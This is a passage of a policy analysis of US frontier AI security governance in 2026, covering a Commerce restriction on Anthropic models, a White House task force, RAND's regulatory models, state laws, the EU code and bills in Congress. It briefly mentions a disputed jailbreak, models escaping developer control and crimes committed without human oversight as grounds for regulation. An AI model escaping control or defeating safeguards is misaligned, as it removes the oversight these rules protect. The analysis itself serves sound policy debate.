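On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce also noted in its letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models.

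Commerce lifted its restriction after Anthropic made a promise that no law required and that the public cannot evaluate. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse.

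Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have had nothing to do with the June directive. Government agencies kept working with the company on Mythos throughout the spring, which suggests that officials were not simply trying to destroy it. But the government has not published its reasons, so nobody outside it can tell whether the directive was a sound security decision or a continuation of the quarrel.

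### Industry influence

AI companies had some influence on the June executive order. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans, and an early draft would have made government review of new models compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version Trump signed made the review voluntary. That outcome would be expected whether or not the companies had captured the process, because the administration already preferred to avoid regulation. Officials also need to ask developers whether a testing plan would work. Publishing the drafts and each company's comments on them would help outsiders distinguish useful advice from lobbying.

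The White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, raises similar questions. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists these participants:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Leader | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
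| Vice chairs | Emil Michael of the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Other members include | Vice President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles |
| From outside government | David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state |

Officials told the Journal that the task force would rely mainly on industry to manage the risks. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the task force has no published role in enforcing the White House accord. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of the models, according to *White House’s AI task force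 gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks, one of the best-known opponents of regulating AI developers, co-chairs that council and so will help lead the assessment of how dangerous their models are.

Other evidence counts against simple capture, since an industry that controlled the government would probably have been treated better. Hegseth and Michael tried to drive Anthropic out of the defence industry, and Ferguson's agency is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump has also ruled out regulation that some of the companies' leaders requested.

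A more likely danger is that some companies gain influence over how officials treat others. If the report about Jassy is right, he complained to the White House about an Anthropic product shortly before the government made Anthropic withdraw it. His company, Amazon, develops its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so he may well have been sincere. Even so, a private process gives every company a reason to stay close to the White House and bring it bad news about competitors.

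### Limiting the power

#### Published criteria and a deadline

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law. Officials could keep the details of a hacking test secret and still publish who decides, what kinds of ability matter and how a developer can respond.

Emergencies need an exception, since a month of consultation would be too slow if criminals already had a working jailbreak. An emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse after two weeks unless officials gave the developer written reasons and other departments agreed. This rule would have allowed the June directive but required Commerce to justify it by 26 June.

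#### Review by courts

The lawsuits forced the Pentagon to give its reasons. When the government had to defend the four-page memo, it largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models the military was already using. Officials may also reason more carefully when they expect a judge to read their reasoning.

But courts are slow, and they hesitate to overrule officials on security. The California court issued its final ruling six months after the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's action while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The June directive ended within 18 days, a week after one company sued to overturn it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply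 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government could choose between two laws and needed to win under only one. Courts are therefore better at discouraging repeated abuse than at reversing a short shutdown in time.

#### A civilian tester

Ordinary people cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can benefit from a tester that is independent of both the companies and the White House. AP compares CAISSI with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. CAISSI no longer publishes its results, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

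Better coordination would have helped in June, but the move would make it harder for the centre to stay independent. Congress could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its findings, except for details that would help attackers. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis and steady funding would make it harder for one administration to let the centre decline.

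#### A threat fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent centre where intelligence agencies and frontier developers could share classified information about threats. Hersman compares the events of June to a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed set of facts.

Agencies and developers would share information through the centre. Agencies would explain how hostile groups try to obtain dangerous weapons, so that developers could base their filters on real behaviour instead of guesses. Developers would report suspicious use of their models, leaving out unnecessary personal details, so that analysts could see whether the same group had approached several companies.

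Hersman would prioritise biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Cyberattacks are common and organisations already have ways to warn each other about them, whereas biological attacks are rare and the most useful information about them is highly classified. According to a study she cites, the best models in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of knowledge, although making a weapon takes more than knowledge. She argues that CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the existing information sharing centres lack the legal powers, classified computers and cleared staff to handle the classified information.

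A fusion centre would help most with the government's lack of skill. It might have shortened the dispute in June, because Anthropic could have seen the evidence through a secure channel instead of hearing about it. But it would do little to prevent capture, and might make it worse, because officials and companies would work closely together where the public could not watch. It would also give intelligence agencies access to information about customers. Hersman wants strong protection for civil liberties, which would probably require an inspector from outside the centre with full access to its records. The centre's secrets would also attract the kinds of hackers who stole data from the Office of Personnel Management.

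#### Spreading authority

Anton Leicht's proposal to divide control of AI among several institutions applies to ordinary security decisions as well as to a government takeover. An official with a grudge would have to persuade people who did not share it. For example, Commerce could propose a restriction, CAISSI could check the technical evidence, and keeping the restriction for more than a few days could require another department's agreement.

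Dividing authority helps only if the institutions can disagree. The task force brings the intelligence director, the Pentagon and the FTC together under the president's chief of staff. That could end the confusion of spring 2026, when the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models while the NSA started using a new one. It could also mean that a company's trouble with one agency soon spreads to all of them.

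### Evidence that a government can do the job

The clearest test is whether officials treat companies alike. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. CAISI could run the disputed method on both models and publish whether the results differed. If the results were the same, Commerce would have to explain why it had restricted only one model.

A tester should also track how accurate its predictions are. CAISSI could record a prediction about each model before release, such as whether outsiders will defeat its safeguards within three months, and publish the results later. Because only a few frontier models come out each year, it would take a while to learn whether the centre's predictions were reliable. But repeated false alarms or missed dangers would still become apparent sooner than if it published nothing.

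Agencies that hold frontier models should face the same tests they propose for developers. An independent team could try to steal the Pentagon's copies, and an inspector general could report which kinds of attackers the defences would probably stop. If the government's copies were less secure than the developers' own, the first step in protecting the models would be to give agencies fewer copies.

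The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about mid-February 2027, though it may take longer. It is chartered to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents and to recommend improvements. It could also answer the twelve questions from June. Several members took part in the decisions that most need explaining, so a frank account of those decisions would be unusually good evidence that the government can correct itself.

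## Binding rules or voluntary cooperation

The US government has mostly asked frontier AI developers to cooperate on security. Binding rules would set a minimum standard for every developer, including any that refuse to cooperate, and would penalise those that fell short. Developers would have to spend time and money complying, and badly written rules could commit them to the wrong defences.

### RAND's four models

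Besides studying existing regimes in other industries, Mitch and colleagues described four ways of securing frontier AI and rated each one.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator created by Congress sets requirements, inspects developers and can suspend their work | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass a security review before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
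| Industry certification | An industry group sets requirements and outside auditors check its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with cooperation | Companies choose their own protections, and the government offers standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews. They also apply to each model as designed, so an underfunded regulator could do much worse than "high", as the enforcement of health-privacy rules shows.

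Under the first approach, a regulator would sort AI models by the number of calculations used to train them. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ would have to defend them against attacks by states, and government hackers would test the defences. Models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would need basic protections and a yearly audit. A developer that failed an inspection would usually get 30 to 90 days to fix the problem. If it didn't, fines would start at $100,000 for gaps in paperwork and at $10 million for systemic failures, and the regulator could halt training.

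Authorisation for federal use would apply only to companies that want government business, but it would close a gap in existing approvals. Agencies already get frontier models through approved cloud services, whose approval does not fully cover the systems developers use to build the models.

Industry certification would be hard to enforce. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards depended on government-authorised powers. An AI industry group could enforce its rules with little besides peer pressure and bad publicity, and members might leave if it published their failures.

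The White House accord is closest to self-regulation with cooperation, although its promise of outside audits resembles certification.

### What current laws require

A law can require companies to meet a stated level of protection, or only to publish their plans and report incidents. The American state laws on frontier AI take the second approach. Europe's code of practice goes further, but it lets each developer set much of its own goal.

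| Rule | In effect | What it requires on security | Required level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a plan that covers the protection of unreleased model weights, and follow it | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
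| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Name the attackers that the defences should stop, and install defences that match | At least criminals and other non-state hackers, and insiders |

#### The state laws

SB 53 also requires developers to protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explained while the bill was pending. The law makes voluntary promises legally binding by requiring developers to follow their published plans, but it requires less of a developer whose plan promises little.

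The reporting duty also has a large gap. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. So a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence agency had copied its best model. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have required a report either.

Anthropic wrote that much of the plan it published under SB 53 reflected practices it had followed for years. The law therefore placed little burden on the company but may not have improved its security much. It could matter more for developers that had published less.

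The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had not installed the protections described in its published plan, which reading the plan alone would not reveal.

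#### The European code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the law another way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

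A developer that signs the code must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside hackers who do not work for a state. This roughly matches the attackers at RAND's SL3. The code lists suitable defences but lets developers use others that achieve the same purpose. Developers must also report stolen model weights within days, even if no one has been hurt.

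Europe's rules therefore come much closer than American ones to setting a required level of protection. They also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so an equally strict American rule would add little cost for those that already comply.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several proposals would go beyond the state laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed proposal. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care", requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the talks.

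MeriTalk summarises a framework that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published in October. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says his July plans included a testing process led by NIST. Warner and two other Democrats have since introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

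Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft of its own, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who checks | Who can stop a model, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department official sets minimum requirements for developers' plans | Yearly outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
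| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Congress requires reasonable care | The commerce secretary can demand proof and send government auditors | The government, with a role for federal courts; the evidence it would need is still under negotiation |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | Audits must confirm the safeguards before release; MeriTalk mentions no official who could block a model |
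| Warner's July proposals | NIST | A testing process led by NIST | The summaries mention no power to stop a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers write their own safety plans | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department shows a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |

#### How much danger would justify stopping a model

Anthropic's draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. But the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers,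 although it covers more kinds of weapon and some crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

The two bills differ more in who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first. That gives developers more protection from an official with a grudge, but could delay action by days in an emergency.

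Either bill would also limit the government. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April, such as the June restriction on Anthropic's models, amount to a licensing system in practice. Developers may therefore face compulsion whether or not Congress passes a law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have had to state the reasons for the June restriction and the conditions for ending it, and the disputed jailbreak might not have met the act's test for a restriction. But the limit applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might try to cite another reason.

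#### What the bills require on theft

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they protect "nonpublic" model weights. It does not specify which attackers they must stop, but the new Commerce official could set a minimum by regulation. Any unauthorised access to the weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. So would any loss of control, a category that would probably have included the Hugging Face attack.

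Anthropic's draft is based on its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposed requiring developers to be secure, not only to publish a plan. Developers would have to maintain a security programme that could withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, and regularly hire people to attack it. The protection would have to match the consequences of a theft. But the proposal names no security level, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the programme was strong enough.

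Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is its test for whether a model is safe enough. Licensed verifiers would check whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a theft would cost society $100 billion and the self-interested developer accepted a 6.3% chance of it, an expected loss of $6.3 billion. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits would pass, even though spending another $1.1 billion on security would reduce the expected loss by $4.9 billion. It would be better for verifiers to check whether further protection would be worth its cost.

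#### The new Congress and a possible veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so a bill would need votes from at least four Republican senators.

A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Democrats might instead attach AI rules to a bill the president wants, as lawmakers from both parties are trying to do with limits on chip exports.

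Some Republicans are interested, including Cruz, who hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

### Burden on small developers

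Security rules can keep small companies out of a market. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees lack the staff to manage cybersecurity requirements, and so see them as a significant barrier to defence contracts. The GDPR also hurt small European businesses.

The frontier AI proposals mostly avoid this by setting high thresholds:

| Proposal | Developers that would need a security plan |
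|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Both also require a minimum amount of computing power for training. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would check only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

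A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an audit. At $1 million a year, the audit would cost about 0.3% of the company's average annual AI spending. The company could also save some work by starting from a free template, such as the one METR (2025) based mainly on the European code. RAND's hypothetical regulator would be harder on small developers, because it would require yearly audits for models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power in its top tier.

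High thresholds can also leave out dangerous models. Suppose a start-up raised $2 billion from investors and trained a frontier model but had not sold anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report incidents but would not need a plan for protecting its weights, because it had no revenue. With no legal duty to improve its security, the start-up could leave the model easy to steal. Anthropic's framework would cover the start-up if it spent more than $1 billion in one year.

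The gap could grow as training methods improve and developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce official could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the official lower the computing threshold for models that show dangerous abilities on a specified test.

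#### Are the fines large enough?

The fines are small compared with what a developer might save by neglecting security. In the earlier example, the developer that stood to lose $5 billion would be about $850 million worse off if it spent as much on security as society needed. New York's $1 million fine for a first violation would hardly affect its decision about how much to spend. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasts a year. Fines of that size could persuade a developer to spend more if inspectors found several violations, but only if the rules required the higher level of security.

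### Rules that favour the companies proposing them

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A company that writes its own rules might try to burden competitors or avoid serious oversight.

The first suspicion does not fit Anthropic's draft very well, because the rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt most small companies. But a rule can still help a company that already complies with it if competitors have to catch up.

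There is more reason to worry about weak oversight in Anthropic's draft AI safety bill. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would be the only agency able to halt a model, and it would need a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

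Anthropic's position in the Senate talks was also mixed. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put a deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose more about their risks to the public, which would have made the bill stricter. It reportedly also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders, and removing that power would have made the bill weaker. Lawmakers can judge each provision on its merits, but a single company should not be able to hold up the whole bill.

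### Open-weight models

The FRONTIER Act would protect only nonpublic weights, because rules against theft make no sense for weights that a developer has already published. It would treat publishing a model's weights as a major change that requires a new risk assessment.

Other rules could make open-weight models illegal without mentioning them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. A developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so publishing the weights of a covered model would be illegal unless lawmakers limited the requirement to systems the developer controls.

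That might be the right policy for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But Congress should decide it openly, because researchers and companies rely on open weights. Hugging Face used them when it investigated the attack on its servers.

Open-weight models also limit what American rules can achieve. Once a foreign company publishes a model as capable as an American one, a thief has much less reason to steal the American weights. The European code therefore exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is available to download. An American law could do the same, which would spare developers the cost of guarding old models and concentrate protection on the ones thieves most want.

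### Delay and competition with China

Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported an early draft of the House legislation, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Her concern is a reason to pass a single national law rather than to have no law. Thune has also said Congress can set limits on the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race.

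How much delay a rule causes depends on whether it holds up releases or slows research. If the government took 30 days to review each model before its release, while the developer kept working on the next one, customers would get every model a month late, but the delay would not grow. A rule that slowed research by 10% would put the developer about five weeks behind after one year and ten weeks after two.

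Publishing a plan, reporting incidents and having a yearly audit should barely slow research. Cantwell's audits before release could delay products, especially if there are too few auditors. The strictest security measures could slow research the most.

These strict measures are also the ones designed to stop Chinese intelligence agencies. They might slow an American developer and reduce its lead, but without them China might steal its best model. Nobody has good estimates of either loss. This uncertainty is a reason to require protection against criminals and insiders first, since that causes less delay, and to have the government share the cost of defences against states.

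### State laws displaced by a federal one

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, including rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. This provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws.

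One national standard would save developers from writing similar reports for several states with different deadlines. But the federal law could be weaker in practice than the state laws it would override, even if its written requirements were stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives developers at least a year to publish their security plans and get their first audit. Until then, they might have no legal duty in the United States to publish a plan.

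The group also objects that the override would be permanent. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden a much wider range of state laws, but only for three years unless Congress extended the period (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

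Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules are working. It could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged in a letter to Senate leaders. Trahan is reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. These changes would protect the public better but could make the bill harder to pass, because technology companies and many Republicans want a single standard.

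In its June framework, Anthropic accepts a federal override of state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the measures Anthropic recommends, and only on the subjects Congress chooses to regulate. This is sensible, but Congress would have to judge the law by the staff and budget it provides as well as its text. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what the centre gets now. A federal law that overrode state laws without similar funding could leave developers with less oversight than they have now.

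### Evidence that would favour compulsion

How the companies carry out the White House accord will soon provide some evidence of how well voluntary cooperation works. If some miss its December and January deadlines, or adopt standards that don't cover theft, the case for binding rules will be stronger. If all of them meet the deadlines and publish audits that reveal real weaknesses, Congress will have more reason to wait.

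Illinois offers a better test because its audits do not begin until 2028. An independent team could try to break into each large developer's systems in 2027 and again after the first audits. If the developers had by then corrected weaknesses they had known about but left alone, the audits would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would still be uncertain, since the European rules and improvements in AI would also affect security over the same period.

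Binding rules would also be easier to justify if the auditors found that companies had not installed the protections they described, as happened with American defence contractors. If they found that every developer could already stop criminals and insiders, the case for requiring SL3 would be weaker, but it would still be unclear whether any developer could stop a state.
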